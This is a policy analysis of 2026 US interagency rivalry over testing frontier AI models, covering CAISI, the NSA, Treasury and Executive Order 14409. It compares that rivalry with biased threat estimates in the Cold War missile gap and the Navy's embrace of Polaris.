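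Commerce's supporters argued that CAISI already had a robust evaluation system and well-qualified AI experts, according to a summary of the Post's story in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). They also argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon, The Next Web reported. The argument for the intelligence agencies was that they had more experience with hacking and classified threats. Uren thought these agencies should take part but not control the whole process, partly because the NSA does not specialize in biological or chemical weapons.

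The two sides also wanted different things from testing. Commerce had promoted American AI companies as competitors to China, while some people in the intelligence community wanted to make testing mandatory, according to one of the Post's unnamed sources. Giving the work to the intelligence agencies could therefore have meant stricter tests. An official might have resisted the new center to protect Commerce's authority or out of a principled opposition to mandatory testing, and we can't tell which from the positions officials took.

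The White House had no settled view. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested testing AI models much as the FDA tests drugs. Within hours, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted on X that it was not the president's business to pick winners and losers, according to MEXC. Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourishes amid this kind of indecision.

ONCD's proposal is hard to explain as a simple attempt to expand its own authority, because the new center would not have been part of ONCD. ONCD has 85 staff and few legal powers of its own. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, cites an earlier analysis that found the National Cyber Director's influence depends on being close to the president and having his confidence. ONCD might have gained from moving the work to agencies it already coordinates. It might also have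 believed that the intelligence agencies would do the work better.

### A canceled signing and a second draft

In May, the contest moved to the text of an executive order. *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cited unnamed people who said the NSA might be assigned classified testing of models before release. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying publicly that the order could weaken America's lead in AI.

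David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, reportedly changed the president's mind. According to Frazier, who drew on Politico's reporting, Sacks told Trump that the order might slow American companies while they were only narrowly ahead of China. He also pointed out that leading companies were already cooperating with the government, including by letting CAISI test their models. Neither Cairncross nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the order, knew in advance that Trump would postpone it after weeks of drafting.

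Trump signed a revised version in private on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the May draft and found two notable changes:

- The draft let the government examine a covered model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30 days. Some people in industry had wanted 14.
- The draft required the agencies in charge to consult the director of NIST. The signed order requires them to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST.

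The second change gave Lutnick a formal place in the discussions but no power to decide anything. It may have been a small victory for Commerce. But the order also names the secretaries who oversee the NSA and CISA, so a drafter may only have been making the wording consistent.

News reports disagree about what else was in the draft. The Next Web says it would have given CAISI a formal mandate. That is hard to reconcile with the passage BGR quotes from the draft, which lists NIST only among those to be consulted. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Treasury as running the review program with support from ONCD, the NSA and CISA, whereas the signed order has three joint leads. If BGR's comparison is complete, Treasury was already sharing the lead in May.

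Tech Policy Press pointed out that both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

### Who leads under Executive Order 14409

The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump divided the main tasks as follows:

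| Task | Deadline | In charge | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives for the cyber defense of civilian agencies | 30 days | CISA | Office of Management and Budget, national security adviser, ONCD |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 30 days | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | ONCD |
| Classified test of models' hacking ability, and a voluntary framework for companies | 60 days | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House chief of staff (through ONCD), the president's science and technology adviser, Commerce (through NIST) |
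| Decision on what counts as a covered frontier model | None given | NSA director | ONCD, the science and technology adviser, CISA, others in the Department of War |

Section 2 covers cyber defense. The Department of War and an interagency committee had 30 days to improve the defense of military and classified networks. CISA's directives were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, check those found and decide which to fix first. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA and CISA share the lead on the clearinghouse or only advise Treasury, but BGR reads it as a joint task. PPC Land reported that the clearinghouse was already in the May draft.

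Section 3, on testing, requires Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* takes it to mean the latter. Either way, the director has the main say over which models the government will examine.

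The NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about this decision, or Treasury, although Treasury is a joint lead on the benchmark. Trump does not mention CAISI, the Energy Department or the Director of National Intelligence in the order. They could still take part, because the three leads are to work with "other agencies, as appropriate", and CAISI can contribute through NIST.

Developers choose whether to join the framework. They can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days because the partners get the model first. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

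The three agencies in charge seem to have been given their roles for different reasons. The NSA has the hackers and the classified facilities. CISA has had heavy staff losses, but it can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, a legal power that would be hard to replace. Treasury has no comparable skill or legal power over AI, but Bessent had warned about Mythos early and had got Wiles to listen.

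ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting but did not get the center it had proposed. It leads none of these tasks, though it advises or coordinates on nearly all of the important ones. That role would suit a small coordinating office, and it could also be compensation for not getting the center.

### A memorandum without Commerce

Trump signed NSPM-11 three days later. He addressed it to 15 officials, including the head of the government's personnel office, but not to the Secretary of Commerce. Its subject is the use of AI by the military, the intelligence agencies and others with national security work. Three of its clauses, in the text published by the White House, matter most for testing:

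- Section 4(c) tells the Department of War, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include joint red-teaming, threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and shared security research.
- Section 5(e) tells the intelligence director, the Department of War and the NSA to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices for national security agencies. Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury help to coordinate it.
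- Section 5(f) tells the NSA and the intelligence director to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security. Kratsios and Cairncross, as the president's science and technology adviser and National Cyber Director, review the methods before any publication.

All three had deadlines of 120 days, or early October.

NSPM-11 leaves out Commerce, which is not a national security agency, although Biden's Memorandum 25 on the same subject made Commerce's CAISI the hub. When Trump rescinded Memorandum 25, CAISI lost its written role as industry's primary contact and its right to other agencies' test results. Several agencies could now approach the same developer about red-teaming, because NSPM-11 only calls for them to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable".

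Memorandum 25 had given the Energy Department the lead on testing for nuclear and radiological risks. That role is also missing from the public text of the new memorandum, but Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may have restored it.

NSPM-11 has a clear rationale apart from competition between agencies. Trump complained that previous administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and made agencies dependent on single vendors. An administration that wants soldiers and intelligence officers to have new models quickly would probably have the agencies that use the models write the tests, though it is unclear whether those agencies would test them well.

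### Treasury, ONCD and the summer

The order did not settle who was in charge. According to Politico reporting cited by Frazier, Bessent had pressed for action in the spring because he worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. By mid-June the disagreement had deepened. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, said the two were working closely together.

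Both complaints could be sincere. Cairncross had told the Senate that he lacked a technical background in cybersecurity, and some officials reportedly doubted that he could lead on the subject. But Congress had created his office to coordinate cyber policy, so he had reason to object when Treasury Secretary Bessent took over part of the job. Companies also contributed to Treasury's growing role. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it contacted Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. One of Axios's sources said the private sector trusted him.

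Axios's sources had described Lutnick as out of favor, partly for going off message in television interviews, but his standing improved in June after he used his department's legal authority to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. This did little to help CAISI. The administration told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defended the value of the center's open research and called its experts a trusted resource for AI companies, but Congress did not change the arrangement.

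In July, Fall resigned after about three months. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, also became acting head of CAISI. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It had not done so by November.

The NSA made its own interest public on August 27, when its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. He said the agency was in extensive talks with developers but did not name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. The deadline for designing the voluntary framework had passed at the start of August, and his remarks did not show that the framework was fully operating. The White House had told developers that month that the framework would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download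 and modify.

Kosiba spoke on the record, which makes his statement better evidence than most in this story. But "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, installing a copy on government computers or testing it for dangers. The New York Times reported that month that the NSA was already trying out Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency would ask for every model whether it wanted better tools or control over testing. Kosiba was also following the president's instructions in NSPM-11, which called for making the best models available to national security staff without delay.

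### The intelligence director takes the lead

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The task force coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and Wiles. Its members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and government personnel director Scott Kupor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are also members.

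Trump gave Clayton a coordinating role rather than the testing center that ONCD had proposed in May for Clayton's office. He instructed Clayton to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, but the announcement did not transfer any testers or tests. Clayton's authority comes mainly from his access to the president and his position over the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

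Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce, according to Reuters. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It is not clear whether anyone had changed jobs.

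The Associated Press reported that some critics worried the White House might politicize the center's decisions and alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Commerce still houses the center, but if these reports are right, Lutnick has lost much of his control over its senior staff to the two men he invited in April to help manage it.

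### The NSA's informal power

The most recent account suggests that the NSA's influence has grown beyond the written framework. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not identify the models or name sources for either claim.

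According to VandeHei, the NSA became alarmed when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told it and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then issued a public warning and guidance on moving to stronger encryption.

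On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. In a separate statement, Clayton praised the cooperation between the companies and the government.

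Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA no power to stop a company from releasing a model or doing research. If VandeHei is right, companies have sometimes delayed their models anyway, much as Carpenter would expect when outsiders respect an agency's expertise. Companies might also delay because they fear what the administration would do if they refused. Encryption is central to the NSA's work, since the agency both makes and breaks codes. Yet its warning is not obviously self-interested, because wider use of stronger encryption would make foreign messages harder for the NSA to read.

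### Turf and its rivals

Hostility to Anthropic is the most likely reason for Burns's removal, but it explains much less about the NSA's rise. In mid-July, the Air Force told military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1, then within a month told them to disregard the instruction for now, according to a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The NSA was using Anthropic's most powerful model that summer, and the web page that CAISI had to delete was about three of Anthropic's competitors. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed part of Anthropic's trouble with the administration to personal clashes.

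Industry lobbying explains the canceled signing well and probably explains the shorter review period, but it does not explain why the order put the NSA, Treasury and CISA in charge instead of CAISI. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and the center's arrangement with companies was voluntary, which companies usually prefer to regulation. Companies may have cared more about keeping the system voluntary than about who ran it.

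The standing of individual officials best explains Treasury's role. The department had done little on AI before 2026, and it became a joint lead on a technical benchmark while Bessent had influence with the president's chief of staff. If Treasury keeps that role under a less influential secretary, this explanation will look weaker. Officials' standing could also explain why CAISI lost authority in the spring, when Lutnick was in difficulty, but not why it kept losing authority after he recovered. Clayton's standing can't explain the original proposal to put intelligence officials in charge, because ONCD made it in May and his confirmation hearing wasn't until July.

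The main alternative to turf as an explanation for the NSA's gains is a sincere belief that cyber experts should handle cyber risks. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models with hacking skills, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He had no reason to help Trump's appointees win a bureaucratic dispute, though his committee oversees the NSA. He also thought Commerce should have a role. VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of red-teaming the top models, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's record of testing unreleased models.

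The NSA's expertise would justify giving it the lead on a hacking test. It does not explain why Treasury shares that lead, or why the NSA's director can decide which models are covered without consulting Commerce, whose testers had been studying the same capabilities. Rivalry between agencies could explain Commerce's exclusion, but so could haste, secrecy or a low opinion of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

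The best evidence that agencies were protecting their own authority is Commerce's resistance to the intelligence center and Cairncross's complaint that Treasury was too involved. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and in both cases officials also had substantive arguments. Lutnick's offer to share control of CAISI is evidence against the idea that agencies were only protecting their authority. No public record shows the NSA campaigning for its new powers before it received them, though it could easily have lobbied in secret.

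Mythos and the NSA's skill can therefore explain most of the shift toward the intelligence agencies without rivalry between agencies, and the choices of Trump and his aides explain much of its timing. Internal records of who asked for which clauses in the June order would better test whether rivalry mattered. So would the NSA's response if CAISI, which has testers able to do the work, asked to run the classified benchmark with the NSA.

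## Threat estimates that support budgets

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps decide how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, and it also defends classified networks against hackers. Many agencies both assess a threat and defend against it, and an agency that reports a larger threat has a stronger case for funding. Its estimates may therefore be biased toward threats that justify what it wants to buy.

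Threat estimates can come to support an agency's budget without anyone lying. When evidence is thin, analysts fill the gaps with assumptions, and their superiors are likely to question an assumption more closely if it would make the agency lose a program than if it would help the agency keep one. This bias is subtler than the open promotion that Niskanen expected of bureaus.

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is an unusually good test of this idea. Many American officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The armed services and the CIA recorded separate estimates for the same dates, and satellites later showed roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

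### From bombers to missiles

In the mid-1950s, the armed services were almost solely responsible for estimating Soviet military strength. Government directives largely confined the CIA to economic and scientific intelligence, Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and declassified documents published by the CIA. In a chapter of the same collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the missile gap to an earlier mistake about bombers.

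American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display in July 1955, and Air Force analysts guessed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. The analysts worked out the bomber factory's floor space from wartime German photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would become steadily more efficient and that a second factory would follow. From this they projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, roughly the number the Soviets would need for an attack on the United States, according to American studies.

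Edward Proctor, who ran economic intelligence at the CIA, got the bomber data by taking on a different task, estimating Soviet military spending. His analysts noticed that the planes' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and that Soviet output was therefore about half the official estimate. The Air Force reasonably replied that the sample was too small. Army intelligence sided with the CIA, at a time when the Army was competing with the Air Force for funding.

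The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The intelligence agencies dropped the large bomber forecast because the Soviets now seemed to prefer missiles. A joint estimate in November 1957 predicted 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets hurried. Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts simply moved the figure of 500 from bombers to ICBMs. In December, the agencies brought the date forward to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 review by the intelligence officer Howard Stoertz in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

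### Separate estimates for the same dates

These joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, let agencies record their disagreements in footnotes. Stoertz recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that the large differences between the services did not appear at the beginning.

The expected Soviet missiles did not appear. In November 1958, a panel of outside experts expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by July 1959. By late August, they had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, and the CIA began to lower its forecasts.

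By August 1960, the agencies could no longer agree on a single estimate. They instead described three possible Soviet missile programs, and each agency chose the one it found most likely. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* reproduces their conclusions and dissents. The figures below are for launchers ready to fire, which matter more than missiles in storage. The forecasts for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and Bird and Bird provide the June 1961 estimates and the true figures.

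| Agency | Mid-1961, as forecast in August 1960 | Mid-1961, as estimated in June 1961 | Mid-1963, as forecast in August 1960 | Mid-1963, as forecast in June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | "A few" | 200 | 100–200 |
| CIA | 150 | 50–100 | 400 | 150–300 |
| State Department | 150–200, toward the high end | 75–125 | 400–700 | 200–450 |
| Air Force | 200 | At least 120 | 700 | 550 |
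| Actual launchers, from later analysis | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The CIA's row for June 1961 comes from the main text of the joint estimate. In August 1960, the intelligence chief of the Joint Staff and an assistant to the secretary of defense took the same position as the State Department.

New evidence soon settled most of the argument. In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes, though the early pictures were blurry and covered only part of the country. By the summer of 1961, analysts could see that many suspected missile bases were something else. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, which was still an overestimate.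 The Air Force dissented again, predicting a faster and larger buildup.

### Did the estimates follow the money?

The order of the estimates fits the theory well. The Air Force wanted thousands of ICBMs and more bombers, and it gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which would have lost money to the Air Force, gave the lowest. The CIA bought no missiles, and its figures fell in between. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, who wrote a secret history of the episode for the CIA, concluded that the 36 dissenting footnotes of August 1960 "supported the short-term interests of the individual services." But the CIA was a rival in this dispute and gained a larger role in military intelligence afterward, so its historians were not neutral either.

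Budgets may explain why the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was about four times the Army and Navy's, but most of the error must have had another cause. The Air Force's forecast was 50 times too high, the CIA's nearly 38 times, and the Army and Navy's more than 12 times, even though the Army and Navy had a reason to give low figures. For mid-1963, the lowest forecast was only about twice the true figure and the highest was nearly eight times, so the disagreement between services mattered more.

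The State Department is another difficulty. It had no missiles to buy, yet its estimates were higher than the CIA's in both years.

The Navy's position is also hard to interpret, because its budget interests could have explained a high estimate of Soviet forces equally well as a low one. A small Soviet force weakened the case for Air Force missiles. But the Navy was building Polaris submarines, whose missiles would be almost impossible to destroy in a surprise attack, and a large Soviet force would have been an excellent argument for buying more of them. Personal conviction also played a part. Keith Brewer of naval intelligence had worked on the American atomic bomb and, according to Kaplan, could not believe that the Soviets had the skill to match it. For years the Navy's estimate of Soviet bomb material was about a fifth of other agencies' estimates.

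The way the Air Force handled its evidence is more revealing than its estimates. It kept a long list of suspected Soviet launch sites and briefed senior officials on it without giving the underlying data to the interagency committee that studied missiles. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to ask his own service for a written version. A working group later checked about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the known test range. It rated four others as possible sites and none as probable.

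The Air Force also resisted putting its bombers in hardened shelters. If its leaders believed that Soviet missiles could soon destroy the bombers on the ground, we would expect them to want shelters. They objected that shelters might cost $10 billion or more and still fail to protect the planes from radiation. They preferred to spread the bombers among more bases and keep some in the air. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that these measures justified a larger fleet, while shelters would have made one less necessary. The choice could also have been an honest judgment about cost.

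### Poor evidence and sincere mistakes

The analysts could follow Soviet missile tests by radar and intercepted signals, but they could not see most of the country. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the joint estimates, wrote in a draft briefing note in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal." According to the papers in the CIA history, he would have preferred to give no numbers, but the missiles were too important for that.

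In their dissenting footnotes, officers interpreted the same lack of evidence differently. The Army's intelligence chief thought that if years of searching had revealed no missile bases, there were probably few to find, and that ignoring this would lead to overestimates. His Air Force counterpart reasoned from Soviet aims, believing that the Soviets wanted military superiority and would build whatever force they needed to get it. The Army turned out to be closer to the truth, but an officer who had spent his career planning for nuclear war could sincerely have held the Air Force's view.

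People with less at stake made similar mistakes. The CIA had accepted the figure of 500 missiles in 1957. British intelligence, with much the same raw evidence, did better on Soviet ICBMs but relatively poorly on shorter-range missiles, so having a different budget to defend did not guarantee accuracy. An agency's bias can also spread to careful outsiders. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against smaller Soviet forces, such as 150 or 250 missiles. But after 1958 they received intelligence estimates only from the Air Force, and almost none of them knew that other agencies expected as few as 50.

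President Dwight Eisenhower resisted much of the pressure. In 1958, he had an aide find out what had become of the missing Soviet bombers, and the answer made him skeptical of the new alarm. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, told him that August that the CIA was underestimating the Soviets, but Eisenhower was not persuaded. Still, the administration started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs after the Soviet successes of 1957. Sputnik might have prompted some of that spending whatever the intelligence agencies had estimated.

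Eisenhower's critics suspected a bias in the opposite direction. When the CIA lowered its forecast, senators led by Lyndon Johnson asked its director, Allen Dulles, why the agency had switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to what they probably would build. Eisenhower had an interest in the lower forecast because he was trying to hold down military spending, but it was also more accurate.

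The missile gap therefore gives moderate support to the theory. When the services disagreed, their estimates mostly favored their own interests, and the Air Force kept its high figures the longest. But all the agencies made large errors because they knew so little.

### What the AI testers receive

AI testing budgets are tiny by comparison. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the appropriations statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Transformer reports that CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies upgrade their technology. CAISI is spreading the loan over two years, so it has about $15 million this year.

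Press accounts differ on how far CAISI's budget falls short of that of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI, while the Associated Press put the ratio at about eight. These estimates may be close, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times the $10 million appropriation is $80 million. The main difference is probably whether to count the loan.

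Several proposals would give CAISI more:

| Source of money | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| President's budget request for 2027 | $28 million | Congress has not settled 2027 funding |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | A discussion draft in July 2026 |

The two bills would authorize spending, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House Science Committee's vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million insufficient for the center's work. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it and said that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources attributed the lower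 figure to House rules, which kept the committee from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling.

The president's request is higher than that ceiling. NIST (2026) proposes adding $17 million to CAISI's current $11 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House bill would cut NIST's research to about $725 million, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI is thus asking for more money while the rest of the agency faces cuts, which could make its NIST colleagues less willing to share staff and equipment. In November, lawmakers were still negotiating, with temporary funding due to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

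CAISI's rivals have much larger budgets, but their totals are a poor measure of spending on AI testing. Government Executive (2026) reported that the president requested $32.8 billion for the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration. That is about $90 million a day, more than three times his request for CAISI for the whole year. Nearly all of the $32.8 billion is for purposes other than testing AI models.

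The Energy Department also runs the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI. In July, the government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, although total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is for using AI rather than testing it, and it shouldn't be read as the Genesis Mission's budget. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders can't compare what it requests for its AI Security Center with what it tells the public about AI.

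### Do accounts of AI danger follow budget requests?

NIST justified CAISI's requested increase for 2027 mainly by the need to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and dominate foreign competitors. The Air Force in 1960, by contrast, emphasized the dangers that its own programs addressed, especially when it needed money. CAISI's supporters in the House used language similar to NIST's in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), where they asked for more than the existing $55 million and $10 million, partly to keep America's edge in AI.

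This may still be budget-seeking. An agency does best by promising what its sponsor values, and the Trump administration has valued AI leadership more consistently than AI safety. Under such a president, a testing center might play down dangers to get money, or simply to follow his policy, as executive agencies should. We can't tell which from the wording of a budget request. We also can't tell from CAISI's published reports whether its view of the danger has changed with its prospects, because the reports stopped in June.

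The NSA has more obviously gained from concern about hacking, but no public evidence shows that it raised its threat estimates to get money. Timing alone would prove little, because some budget deadline is nearly always close. News of the agency's warning about encryption, for example, came days before the December 11 funding deadline, but the discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic explain that timing well enough.

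The public record is therefore too limited to show whether any agency's account of AI risk follows its budget request. Historians could study the missile gap because each agency had forecast, under its own name, the number of Soviet launchers for the same date, and someone later counted them. AI testing has no single equivalent count, but agencies could create something close to it.

Before testing a new model, for instance, CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department could each write down what share of fifty flawed programs they expect it to break into. Suppose they predict 30, 50 and 40 percent, and the model scores 35. One result like this would not be evidence that agencies inflate threats to win funding. That theory would look much stronger if the NSA's forecasts were too high for thirty models in a row, and the errors were larger in the months before a budget decision. Researchers would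 also need each agency's internal budget drafts and the dates on which officials changed their estimates, to distinguish an agency seeking money from one that is merely cautious. Even then, the test would cover only predictions of scores. Agencies could agree on a score and still exaggerate or play down the harm a model with that score would cause.

### Testers who cannot afford to check

Too little money can also distort an agency's estimates. Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into 30 percent of the fifty programs when it had a day for each. To check this with ten attempts per program, a tester would need to run the model for a total of 500 days, though it could run many copies at once. A tester that could afford only ten minutes per attempt might measure a success rate of 5 percent. The tester would not know whether the developer had exaggerated or its own test had been too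 short, and an official who saw only the lower figure might feel reassured.

Such a tester has to rely on figures from people who may have interests of their own. An AI company might understate a danger to avoid delay, or stress it to sell tools for defense. Thomas Lanphier tried something similar in 1958. He was assistant to the president of Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, and a large Soviet missile program would have helped the company win contracts. He told Dulles that the Soviets had carried out far more than the six ICBM tests the CIA knew about. Dulles had the interagency missile committee investigate, and it found nothing to support the claim. According to Kaplan, Lanphier had probably heard from Air Force officers who were counting tests of shorter-range missiles. The committee could check his claim because the government had its own radar in Turkey that monitored the Soviet test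 ranges.

A bigger budget does not always lead to better answers. In February 1960, the CIA had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts working on where the Soviets were deploying ICBMs, too few to go through all the material it already held. Yet Roland Inlow, who led much of that work, told Dulles that doubling or tripling their number would probably not speed up progress much over the next year or two. The analysts needed photographs of places nobody had seen. CAISI may be in a better position than Inlow, because developers already give it models to test. With $28 million it could run longer tests and hire more people to interpret the results, but it would still need the companies' permission to see the next model.

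## Policies built around the tools an agency already has

Agencies that agree about a danger may still disagree about how to address it. Each tends to favor the policy that needs its own equipment and skills, partly to protect its budget and partly because its staff understand that policy best. This bias is hard to spot because an agency's tools are often the right ones for the job.

The bias is easier to see when an agency acquires a new tool and changes its opinions to suit that tool. In 1949, US Navy leaders criticized the bombing of cities as ineffective and immoral. Ten years later, the Navy had a missile suited to hitting cities, and its leaders argued that threatening a limited number of cities was enough to deter the Soviet Union.

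### From the B-36 to Polaris

In April 1949, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson canceled the *United States*, an aircraft carrier large enough to launch planes carrying atomic bombs. He did not consult the Navy's top officer or its civilian secretary, and the secretary resigned. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals* describes the carrier's mission as much the same as that of the Air Force's B-36 bomber, its rival for money. In October the Navy took its case to the House Armed Services Committee, which heard 36 witnesses in about two weeks, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the hearings.

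Admiral Arthur Radford testified that fighters could find the B-36 and shoot it down. He also said that bombing from its great height was "effective only on targets of great area", which in practice meant cities, according to Time's *Revolt of the Admirals*. Navy officers called mass bombing militarily unsound and even immoral, the magazine reported in *The Incorrigible & Indomitable*. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that it was the country's first-priority weapon of retaliation. President Harry Truman then removed the Navy's top officer, Louis Denfeld, who had testified against the administration's position.

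Arleigh Burke, who as a captain had run the office that helped prepare the Navy's case, later became the Navy's top officer. In the mid-1950s he started the Polaris program, whose submarines could hide at sea and fire a missile from underwater. But the Army and the Air Force questioned whether the missile was accurate enough to hit "specific targets", as declassified documents in *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009) show. Accuracy mattered less for cities and industrial areas because they were large.

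By 1959, Burke was arguing for "finite deterrence", which meant a fixed list of Soviet government and industrial centers and a force that could destroy them even after a Soviet attack. He accepted that this would "mean killing a lot of people". Radford had criticized the B-36 because it could hit only large targets. The Navy now had a weapon with a similar limitation and had come to see large targets as the right ones.

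Navy analysts had given a reason for keeping the force small. They estimated in 1957 that ten nuclear weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred, so each of the first ten would cause, on average, three times as many as each of the other ninety. The Navy later estimated that about 45 submarines, each carrying 16 missiles, would be enough for its target list. In early 1960, Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough "to destroy all of Russia". He asked why the country also needed bombers and land-based missiles. Stans said he was told this was "someone else's problem".

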